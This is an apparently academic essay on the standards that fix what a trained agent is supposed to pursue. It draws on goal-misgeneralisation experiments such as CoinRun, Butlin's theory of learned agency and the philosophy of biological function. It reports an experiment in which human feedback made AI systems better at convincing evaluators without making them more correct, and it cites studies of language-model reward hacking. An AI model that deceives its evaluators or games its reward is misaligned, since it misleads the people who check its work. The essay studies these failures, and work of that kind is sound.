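# What a trained agent is supposed to pursue: standards for goals that come from training

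## The question and what would count as an answer

A learned agent is a computer system that acts over many steps and gets its dispositions to act from training. Examples include programs that learn to play video games, simulated robots, and many of the systems companies now build on large language models. When a learned agent behaves oddly, people who work with it often say it has the wrong goal. To justify that claim, they need a standard for what the right goal would be. A hand-written chess program has the aim of checkmate in its code, and an animal's drives have a long biological history. A learned agent has no written goal and no ancestors, and philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about what, if anything, makes one goal the right one for it.

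### Reward, intention and what the agent learns

Most of the agents in this debate come from reinforcement learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the method in terms that need little mathematics. At each step the system receives an observation of its surroundings, the state, and produces an output, the action. A number comes back, the reward, which can be positive, negative or zero, together with a new state that depends partly on what the system just did. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that reward adds up to more over a whole run of interaction, or episode. The usual quantity is

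$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ at each step $t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The other common method, supervised learning, gives the system the correct output after every attempt, such as the label "panda" for a picture. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the correct action, and the reward may arrive long after the move that led to it, so the algorithm has to assign credit to earlier actions. One algorithm that Butlin explains, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ is the best action there. A jump that brings no reward itself can therefore acquire a high value because it leads to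 a ledge from which the agent can reach the reward. Engineers often stop training once the agent performs well enough, and the agent then follows a fixed policy that rewards no longer shape.

This section distinguishes three things. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as reward. The intended goal is what the system's trainers wanted it to pursue. The learned goal is what the trained system in fact pursues, as its behaviour and internal workings show.

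Sometimes the training objective and the intended goal coincide. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where success, as judged by a sound proof checker, is exactly the outcome people want. Often the objective and the goal differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. When a training objective captures the intended goal badly, this is usually called goal misspecification. The most important case for this subject, however, is when the objective was fine but the learned goal was still wrong.

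### The coin experiment

CoinRun is an arcade-style game from Procgen, a suite of video games that generate their own levels. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10, for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. The discount factor was 0.999, so a coin reached after 100 steps counted for about nine-tenths as much as one reached at once. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

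The experimenters then moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach in the test levels, and gave the agent no further training. The agent still moved competently through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. This behaviour was consistent when the experimenters repeated the training from different random starting points.

Counting coins alone would hide this, because an agent that runs right will bump into many coins on the way. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, and their agent missed the coin only somewhat less often than such a policy would. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The replication suggests that this small difference may come from the trained agent's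 skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent reveals what it pursues when the coin lies off its path, because it keeps moving right and leaves the coin behind.

It is a guess that the agent had learned to run right, because on the training levels running right also meant running towards a tall wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is strong evidence that the wall was not its target.

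The agent's training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains an actor to pick actions and a critic to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just short of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

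Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The name for this failure is goal misgeneralisation: competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the intended one, although the training signal was correct. Langosco and colleagues speak of an intended objective $R$, the reward that trained the agent, and a behavioural objective $R'$, the reward that the agent now appears to maximise. Their formal definition has two parts. Reward in the new environment must be low, and the agent's path $\tau$ must on average satisfy

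$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

which means that the path is more probable on the assumption that something goal-directed produced it than on the assumption that an arbitrary, unoptimised rule did. They checked the definition in a small grid world. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directedness for paths that led to the spot where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything large.

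In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term without relying on reinforcement learning. A system misgeneralises its goal if, in the test setting, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A system is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, with no tuning, one can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. The definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or to desire it.

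The capability condition excludes systems that simply break, and the paper's main example shows the contrast. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. The coin agent belongs with the second case. It can plainly cross a level, and the 2% result suggests that a little tuning would probably send it to the coin, though the agents in that comparison had seen misplaced coins from the start of training.

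These experiments are several years old and used small agents, but recent work still finds the phenomenon. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never had to choose between in training. A single score per object correctly predicted, for 89.73% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second.

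Researchers have also produced this failure in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer in the biased training set is always option A, and the model comes to pursue the answer's position. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions with one label and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions with another label. They warn that their construction may not resemble failures that arise naturally. This work establishes that current training methods still permit the failure, but it provides much less evidence about how common the failure is in deployed systems.

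### Three questions about one agent

The word "misgeneralisation" implies that the agent made a mistake. A sceptic could reply that the agent generalised, and that some people disliked the result. A fair answer is that when a programmer says her software prints the wrong total, she means wrong by the plan in her head, and nobody finds that puzzling. But then her plan is the standard, and one can ask why that standard, rather than another, should settle what the agent's goal ought to be. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the difficulty. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials). They give only a conditional verdict, that this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems.

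So there are several things one might want to know about the coin agent:

1. Which goal does it have?
2. Which goal is it supposed to have?
3. Which goal does it have authoritative reason to have?

What goal the agent has is a question about how it works and behaves, so evidence like the permeable wall bears on it. The answer may have more than one part. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes behavioural goals, which we ascribe to a system because they describe its behaviour well, from internally represented goals, which are the criteria some process inside the system uses to compare possible plans. The evidence for "move right" in the coin agent is behavioural.

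Kokotajlo distinguishes three things that could determine what goal a large modern system is supposed to have: the written specification, the developers' actual intentions, and whatever the training process in fact reinforced. He shows how each can conflict with the others. Similar conflicts can arise in the coin experiment, even though the experimenters rewarded the coin. In a note on a similar experiment with cheese as the target, he points out that the developers probably intended to prove a point about machine learning rather than to get the cheese. If the developers' intentions are the standard, a coin agent that runs past the coin has done what its developers hoped it would. To say that it was supposed to get the coin, one has to appeal to the reward they chose, or to the intentions of an imaginary developer who simply wanted coins.

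An authoritative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting or wanting something, beyond what some standard requires. A clerk's job description may settle that she is supposed to stamp every form that reaches her desk, but it does not settle whether she has good reason to stamp one that she knows is fraudulent. The same distinction may apply to the coin agent. Even if everyone agreed that it was supposed to get the coin, that would not show that the agent itself has an authoritative reason to get it, or that so simple a system has reasons at all.

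### Hearts, thermostats and trained networks

The second question is about norms. Butlin uses the word to mean "non-arbitrary standards of correctness or of better or worse performance", a much weaker sense than the everyday one, with no moral weight. A glacier is subject to no norm even in this sense, because no way of grinding down a valley would count as getting it wrong.

A heart is subject to a standard, because it is supposed to pump blood. A heart that quivers without moving any is defective, however common such hearts might become. Biology appears to explain why. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. According to the widely held selected-effects theory of functions, that history makes pumping the heart's function, while the thumping noise, which hearts have also always made, is a by-product.

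Explicit design also seems to supply a standard for a thermostat. Someone built the device so that an internal state tracks low temperature and switches on the heating. If it switches on the heating in a heatwave, it has gone wrong, and the designer's plan explains in what respect.

The coin agent resembles both but does not fully match either. People designed the reward, the level generator, the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, but not the disposition to run right, which emerged over 200 million steps of automatic adjustment. No line of code in the finished agent refers to a coin or a wall. The reward function does, in effect, refer to the coin, but it is part of the training set-up and no longer shapes what the agent does by the time the agent meets a misplaced coin.

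Although the comparison with biology initially looks more promising, it does not obviously settle whether the agent is for reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. Training, like natural selection, keeps what has the right effects, and Butlin argues on that ground that learning can also give rise to norms. But the two outcomes went together on every level the agent trained on.

The example of the heart hides a further difficulty, because a learned agent's goals are more like a person's wants than like the pumping of a heart. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selects for genetic fitness, while human beings care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. We may learn from biology what a person's heart is for without learning what the person is supposed to want.

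### Five tests for a proposed standard

Any theory of what a trained agent is supposed to pursue proposes some standard. We can use the following tests to find out how much a given proposal achieves.

1. The source of the standard is not arbitrary.
2. The standard allows for error, so that an agent can have a goal which is wrong by it.
3. It gives a definite verdict on the cases that matter.
4. It applies to the goals of the whole agent and not only to the functions of its parts.
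5. It gives the agent a reason to comply.

Any standard for a glacier is arbitrary. Anyone can grade a glacier on speed, or the coin agent on how long it stays in the air, but no fact makes those the right standards to use. A serious standard has to rest on a fact about how the agent came about, what people made it for, or how it is organised now.

An answer must allow for the agent to pursue the wrong goal, so we cannot infer the right goal directly from the agent's conduct. Langosco and colleagues infer the behavioural objective $R'$ from what the agent does, though they offer it as a description and not as a norm. If $R'$ were the standard, an agent that fell into a pit on its way right would still count as having failed, because it did not get there. But running right could never count as the wrong thing to attempt.

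A usable standard must be definite enough to favour either "get the coin" or "get to the right" on a test level where the coin is on a ledge and the end wall is far beyond it. It can be somewhat vague, for instance about how close to the coin is close enough, but a standard that fits both goals equally well does not answer the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a related situation goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that an agent trained under it may pursue the unintended goal in new conditions.

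Theories of function tend to have trouble explaining what an agent as a whole is supposed to pursue. Butlin points out that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, performs the function of sorting pictures into categories but pursues no goal, much as the heart performs a function without being an agent. In the coin agent, the critic's function is to predict reward. It did this badly on the test levels, where it put a high value on a stretch of wall with no coin beside it. This fault in the critic does not show that the agent had the wrong goal. A theory that assigned the correct function to every component would still need to explain where the agent as a whole is supposed to go.

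The demand for a reason differs from the other tests because a standard can be objective without giving the agents it applies to a reason to meet it. There are right and wrong ways to forge a signature, for example, but this gives nobody a reason to forge well. This test is also the most likely to depend on what the agent is like, since something that cannot respond to reasons may not have any.

A proposal can pass some of these tests and fail others, and which tests matter depends on what the standard is for. An engineer who needs to decide whether an agent is malfunctioning can use a standard that gives the agent no binding reason to follow it, but someone who hopes that a very capable system would recognise the standard and hold itself to it needs one that does. Genetic fitness, for example, would be a standard for human goals with a non-arbitrary source. By that standard, a great many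 people would be in error, and a person's whole life could be judged fairly definitely, but hardly anyone would take it as a reason to have more children.

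## Functions that come from training history

Philosophers of biology developed the idea that a thing's history can determine what it is supposed to do, in order to explain what organs and other traits are for. This idea is why genetic fitness looks like a candidate standard for human goals. If it also holds for the products of training, a coin agent that runs past the coin may be failing in the same sense as a heart that quivers instead of pumping, whatever its makers intended.

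### What hearts and stripes are for

Larry Wright gave an early version of the theory in 1973. On his formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood meets both conditions for hearts, since it explains why hearts are there and results from their being there. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that the formula also fits chairs, since people keep making chairs of a certain shape because they are comfortable to sit on.

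Wright's formula also fits things that have no function. In Christopher Boorse's 1976 counterexample, a hose leaks gas that poisons anyone who tries to mend it, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Wright's formula therefore implies that letting out gas is the leak's function, and that a clogged leak would be defective.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar case, which Wright later conceded. A man grips a pole, the grip lets electricity run through him, and the electricity stops him from letting go. Under the formula, the function of his grip is to let the electricity through. The entry also notes that the formula has trouble with broken things. A heart that cannot pump does not result in pumping, so it seems to have no function that it is failing to perform.

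Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with both problems by tying functions to selection. On Neander's 1991 definition, the function of a bodily trait is whatever earlier traits of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the trait. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its predecessors pumped. Boorse's leak has no such predecessors, so it has no function.

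According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) illustrates this with zebra stripes. On the leading hypothesis, biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. The function of the stripes would then be to deter flies. Having that function is a historical property, like being somebody's sibling or being an igneous rock. The theory allows for error because a trait's function depends on its past and not on what it can do now, so a trait can have a function that it is unable to perform.

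### Learning without copies

Neander's definition mentions genotypes and ancestors, and the coin agent has neither. Most early selected-effects theorists held that only things that reproduce or are copied can have functions of this kind. Critics objected that this denies functions to anything new. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports their objection that Millikan's theory cannot assign functions to behaviour an animal learns through reward and punishment.

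Garson therefore proposes a generalised theory, in which a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and the piercing cry then persists for that reason. Garson's main argument is that the older theory was worth accepting because it explained why a trait exists and how it can malfunction. Differential retention explains both as well, so requiring that traits be copied looks arbitrary.

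Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that their hardness is for resisting the sea. Garson replied that selection needs a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting, and that rocks scattered on a beach do not form one. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson added that each member must interact with many others, and critics responded with rockfalls and rock tumblers. Garson accepts that one version of this objection calls for a substantive revision of the theory, but he points out that requiring copying would not remove the problem. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Neither the crystals nor the bearings' smoothness seems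 to have a function.

Nicholas Shea, on whose work Butlin draws, argues that a feature can persist because of its effects, and so acquire a function, in several ways, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He offers this list instead of a single formula that excludes every hose and rock. He includes natural selection and learning because they build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, across many different circumstances. Even if he drew up the list to get the right answers, this rationale does distinguish learning from the leak, because poisoning one repairer after another never makes the hose more sophisticated.

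### Five elements, and then a goal

Butlin applies this to machines. He identifies five elements in any process of selection or learning that gives rise to norms:

1. an entity, either a population or a single system, with features that the process preserves or modifies;
2. an environment;
3. inputs from the environment to the entity;
4. outputs that affect the environment, where the features determine which input leads to which output;
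5. feedback from the environment, which determines which features last.

For the coin agent, the entity is the network, and the features are its combinations of weights and its dispositions to act. The environment is the game, the inputs are the pixels, the outputs are the moves, and the feedback is the reward and the next screen. Suppose part of the network responds to the edge of a pit by triggering a jump, and that this response is weak early in training. The agent tends to reach the coin in runs where it jumps but not in runs where it falls, so the adjustments strengthen the response until it settles. Butlin would then call the feature stabilised. Its function is to bring about the effect that caused it to be stabilised, which here is plausibly getting the agent over pits.

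One can make the gas hose fit this list too. The hose is the entity, the leak is its feature, the approaching repairer is an input, the gas is an output, and the repairer's collapse is the feedback that preserves the leak. So the five elements describe the structure of a norm-generating process but are not enough to identify one. Butlin still needs Shea's reasons for counting learning, but not leaks, as such a process. He adds that every real form of learning either evolved or was designed, so learning processes have functions of their own.

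So far this account gives functions to an agent's parts, but the question about the coin agent concerns the whole agent. To address it, Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency. Dretske's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, that is enough for pecking to count as an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, the image classifier, meets the same conditions but does not seem to be pursuing anything. It has a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to output "panda" on that pattern because of the correlation.

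Butlin's remedy is to require that learning be sensitive to instrumental value. Information about which inputs follow which outputs must influence the learning process, and the process must have the function of promoting a specific form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. When these conditions hold, one can explain a single output by its contribution to how the episode turns out. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because the whole system interacts with the environment throughout an episode. AlexNet's outputs can't be explained this way, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

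### A reward two steps away

The Q-learning rule shows how a learning process can be sensitive to instrumental value. In Butlin's example, an agent in state $s_1$ can choose between two actions. Action $a_3$ brings more immediate reward, but $a_2$ leads to a second state, $s_2$, from which action $a_4$ leads to a high reward.

To see the arithmetic, let $a_3$ pay 1 and end the episode. Let $a_2$ pay nothing, let $a_4$ pay 10 and end the episode, and let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. After each action the agent compares its old estimate with the Q-learning target, $R + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

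$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

All estimates start at 0, and for simplicity the agent moves each estimate all the way to its target.

| Run | State and action | Target | Old estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_1, a_2$ | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $s_2, a_4$ | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | $s_1, a_3$ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $s_1, a_2$ | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
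| 3 | $s_2, a_4$ | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | $s_1, a_2$ | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

On the first run the agent gets the reward of 10, but only its estimate for $a_4$ rises. After the second run its estimates for the opening moves are 1 for $a_3$ and 0 for $a_2$, so an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep choosing $a_3$. If the agent tries $a_2$ once more, the 10 already recorded for $a_4$ enters the target for $a_2$, and the estimate for $a_2$ rises to 9. From then on the errors along this route are zero and the agent prefers $a_2$.

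Real systems usually move each estimate only part of the way. If this agent moved its estimates halfway each time, its estimate for $a_2$ would be 0, 2.25, 4.5 and about 6.2 after its first four trips along the route, and would keep rising towards 9.

Action $a_2$ never yields a reward itself. The agent takes it because of where it leads, which is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour. With $\gamma$ set to 0, the target for $a_2$ would be 0 on every run, and the agent would take the reward of 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, it would still prefer a route on which the reward of 10 arrived at the twenty-second step, because that reward would be worth about 1.09 at the start.

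Butlin's account extends beyond this algorithm. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many episodes to the end and averages the total reward that followed each choice. It need not represent which state a choice led to, but where its choices lead still affects the totals, and he thinks this is sufficient. Model-based systems learn what each action tends to bring about and use this knowledge to look ahead before acting. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that these systems are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons, whereas reinforcement learners in general reach only a minimal form of agency.

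The coin agent learned by yet another algorithm, but every jump it made on the way to the coin was also a case of $a_2$, because its only reward came from the coin. By Butlin's criteria, it is an agent with a goal.

### Which systems have goals

One of Butlin's main examples of an agent is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It received the pixels on the screen and the game score, and it used a version of the rule above. AlexNet and DQN are both neural networks that pick the output with the highest value, and neither does much reasoning as it responds. Butlin thinks they differ in how their dispositions came about, because training reinforced DQN's outputs for leading to later rewards and AlexNet's for matching a label.

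Reward alone does not give a system a goal. In a multi-armed bandit problem, which resembles a row of slot machines, a system has to find out which of several options gives the highest average reward. The system learns from its rewards, but its choices do not change the situation it faces next, so Butlin says that such systems are not generally agents. A planner that works out the best policy from a model its programmer supplied is not an agent either, because it has not learned anything.

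Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and then train a second network, by supervised learning, to give the same outputs. Butlin holds that DQN is an agent and this mimic is not, even if the two behave identically. The moves the mimic reproduces did have instrumental value, which explains why they are in its training data. But the mimic's training would have worked in exactly the same way if those moves had been useless.

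It is less clear whether a frozen system, which still acts but no longer learns, is an agent. Butlin prefers to start with actions, which are outputs explained by the right kind of learning. On this view, a network gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after training stops. An alternative is to define an agent by its capacity to learn in the right way, but then an untrained network would already be an agent and a frozen one would no longer be. The choice matters for the coin agent, which had finished training when it met a misplaced coin. If freezing had removed its goal, it could not have been pursuing the wrong one.

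Butlin's verdict on language models before fine-tuning is negative. They learn to predict the next word of existing texts, and their predictions during this training do not affect which text they see next. They therefore cannot learn to produce a word for what it allows them to do later. When people use such a model to write, its words become part of its input, but its training gave it no chance to learn to exploit this. Butlin extends the verdict to translation systems that compare several complete sentences before committing to one. He argues that their outputs are whole sentences, which the systems do not select for their effects on later inputs.

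### Language models after reinforcement learning

In 2022, Butlin said that reinforcement learning sometimes improves a language model further. Companies now rely on it heavily, rewarding their models for outputs such as correct answers to mathematics problems and code that passes its tests. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* treats reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and gives the example of a step-by-step answer to a riddle about how many sisters someone has.

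Whether such training gives a model goals in Butlin's sense depends partly on what counts as an output. Suppose a model writes a reply, receives a score for it, and moves on to an unrelated question. If the output is the whole reply, the model is much like the system with the slot machines, since nothing it writes affects its next input. If each word is an output, the reply is an episode in which every word becomes part of the input for the next, and training can reinforce an early step in the reasoning because it makes a correct answer possible fifty words later. Butlin's remark about translation favours treating the whole reply as the output, but his treatment of Monte Carlo control suggests that a model can have goals even if it receives only a single score at the end. Treating each word as an output seems better here, because this training adjusts how the model chooses each word according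 to the reply's score.

The difficulty disappears when the training involves tools. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, tries again and receives a reward if the tests pass. It is interacting with an environment in the way Butlin describes, because the error message depends on what the model wrote, and running a program that is likely to fail can be worth doing for the information it provides. On his account, a model with a long history of such training is an agent. But not everything it produces has to be an action. Its habit of making verbs agree with their subjects, for instance, may come almost entirely from the earlier stage in which it predicted text.

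These models went through more than one kind of training, which raises the question of which part of that history determines function. Biologists face the same problem with the forelimbs of flightless birds. The ancestors of penguins and emus used theirs to fly, but flight is no longer what these limbs are for. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. On that view, a preference that a model acquired early and that no longer increases its reward would be a leftover, like an emu's wing. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preferences from the first stage of training through the second, and some of these may have been such leftovers.

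Garson, on the other hand, allows a single trait to have conflicting functions that come from different processes. The brain's reward system may have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex and also, in an addict, the learned function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. He considers such conflicts an interesting result of the theory, not a problem for it. They are less helpful to anyone who wants to know what a particular model is supposed to do, because a standard that requires two incompatible things doesn't give a definite answer.

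### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

All of this assumes that training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm works out, for every weight $w$, how the loss $L$ (a measure of how badly the network is doing) would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

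$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, the loss is a quantity that the algorithm computes from rewards, such as the squared temporal-difference error.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe training as a form of artificial selection. They argue that weight configurations that reduce the loss are more likely to survive, much as traits that raise fitness are, and that a configuration's function is its role in reducing the loss. The crucial difference, they say, is that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes the weights in a direction calculated to be an improvement. They do not think this matters, because in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

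They seem to be right about randomness. If a quirk of zebra chemistry had made mutations for stripes much more common than other mutations, stripes would still have lasted because they kept flies away, and that would still be their function. In the selected-effects theory, a feature's function depends on why the feature stays, and much less on how it first arose.

The positive argument is weaker, because optimisation is not enough for a goal. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl minimises a quantity, and people often explain gradient descent by comparing it to such a ball. But the ball is not supposed to reach the bottom, and it has not malfunctioned if it sticks halfway down. The theory requires that features persist because of their effects.

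A more serious difference is that gradient descent has no obvious population. Striped and stripeless zebras both existed, and the striped ones left more offspring. A network in training has only one set of weights at a time. The algorithm calculates how to change those weights without ever building the rival networks that would have done worse. Each step replaces the old weights with slightly different ones, so it is unclear what survives or what it has outlasted. This is an obstacle to applying Garson's definition, which requires differential reproduction or retention in a population.

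The connections inside a network could be treated as the population. They all contribute to the same output and the same error, so how much one changes depends on the others. This makes them a little like Garson's neurons, and they interact much more than the rocks in a pile do. But training an ordinary network changes the strengths of its connections without removing any, so it is somewhat strained to say that some outlast others.

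Selection is easier to find in the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, at first more or less at random, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more frequent at the expense of the rest. The infant's cry is a case of the same kind, and Garson accepts that it acquires a function. So the coin agent's disposition to run right is plausibly a product of selection, even if the algorithm that adjusted its weights is not itself a selection process. The case for AlexNet is weaker, because the label gives the algorithm the right answer and the network does not have to produce it first.

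Butlin does not need to settle whether learning from feedback is a type of selection, because on Shea's view it gives rise to functions in its own right. Butlin concedes that the analogy between learning and selection is imperfect, but he thinks they share what matters, since in both cases features persist because of their effects and complicated adaptations build up over time. This position seems reasonable, but it means that the case for learning no longer follows from the case for natural selection, and it gives someone who thinks that only copying can confer functions no strong reason to change their mind.

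Such a person could instead use Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. Something can derive a function from the mechanism that made it, if that mechanism has the function of making things of that sort. Garson reports Brandon Conley's suggestion that a synapse could get its function this way, even if no synapse has ever reproduced. By the same reasoning, the features of a trained network could derive their functions from the learning algorithm. But the algorithm got its function from the people who wrote it. If the derivation ends there, the standard for the coin agent comes from human intentions after all, and its training history only passes that standard on.

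### Chance duplicates and copied weights

If a thing's function depends on its history, two things can be exactly alike and have different functions. The famous illustration is Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp. His heart pumps blood, though no process selected it for pumping, and he seems to want his dinner without ever having learned anything. Butlin accepts in a footnote that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

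The equivalent for the coin agent is a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happen to match the agent's exactly. This network would also run to the right on every level and pass the coin whenever the coin was out of its way. According to the historical view, there is nothing this network is supposed to do, so it makes no mistake in passing the coin, while the trained agent may be making one. Many people find this absurd, because no test on the two networks could reveal the difference.

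A defender can point out that some ordinary properties depend on history. Being a sibling is one, and being a forgery is another, since examining two bank notes may not show which is forged. Having a function might be a third. Garson adds that the selected-effects theory, like the claim that water is H₂O, is meant to identify the thing in the world that people are talking about, rather than what they have in mind when they speak of functions. Biologists' usage matters as evidence, but intuitions about creatures that assembled themselves in swamps count for rather little, because biologists never meet such creatures. Tugby rejects the selectionist theory as a complete account of functions, but he too thinks that its reliance on history is not a decisive objection by itself.

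This is a reasonable defence of the theory as biology, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants a standard for machines. An engineer who found the lucky network on a disk would have as much reason to repair it as to repair its trained twin, and would probably say the same thing was wrong with both. The historical theorist has to reply that the engineer is judging by another standard, perhaps what she wants the network to do.

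Chance duplicates of trained systems won't occur in practice, but copies are common. When a company finishes training a model, it saves the weights to a file and loads them onto many machines. None of these running copies went through the training. Butlin says his claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms, and that an output counts as an action only if the system that produces it has undergone the right kind of process. On a strict reading, hardly any deployed system is an agent, because a different implementation was trained.

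This reading seems implausible, and the theory of biological function suggests a better one. A newborn's heart has never been through natural selection either. It has a function because it belongs to a lineage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a series of traits connected by mechanisms of inheritance. Loading weights from a file is an exceptionally faithful mechanism of inheritance. If training had produced a different disposition, the copies would have had it too, but the lucky network would have been the same. The copies can therefore inherit the original's functions and goals, unlike Swampman, who has no lineage to inherit from.

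This answer makes Butlin's verdict on mimics harder to maintain. The mimic's dispositions also depend on DQN's training, since the mimic would have learned to play differently if DQN had. The process that produced the mimic was insensitive to instrumental value, but so is copying a file. Butlin could reply that a copy inherits the very features that training stabilised, while a mimic has only features of its own that yield the same outputs. This distinction is principled, but it depends heavily on how the network works internally, and a mimic might well develop internal features that closely resemble its teacher's.

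Developers often train a small language model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one that has been through reinforcement learning. If Butlin is right about mimics, only the large model has goals, even when the two behave alike. But if imitation counts as inheritance, the small model takes on the large one's goals along with its habits, including any the large model was not supposed to have.

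## What teleosemantics says about goals

Training may give part of the coin agent the function of getting it over pits. Unlike such a function, a goal is always a goal of doing or getting something in particular, such as touching the coin. Philosophers use "content" for what a mental state is about and "representation" for a state that has content. According to teleosemantic theories, a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. If one of these theories is correct, the history that gives an agent's internal states their functions also determines what those states are about, and it might determine whether the agent has the wrong goal.

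### How a representation can be mistaken

According to the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it, which would make error impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the cat-representation, the theory implies that the representation is about cats or crumpled paper, and that the person made no mistake.

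Teleosemantics avoids this result by asking what a state is supposed to correspond to. In Fred Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state R indicates a condition C, in his strict sense, if the probability of C given R is 1 under certain background conditions:

$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

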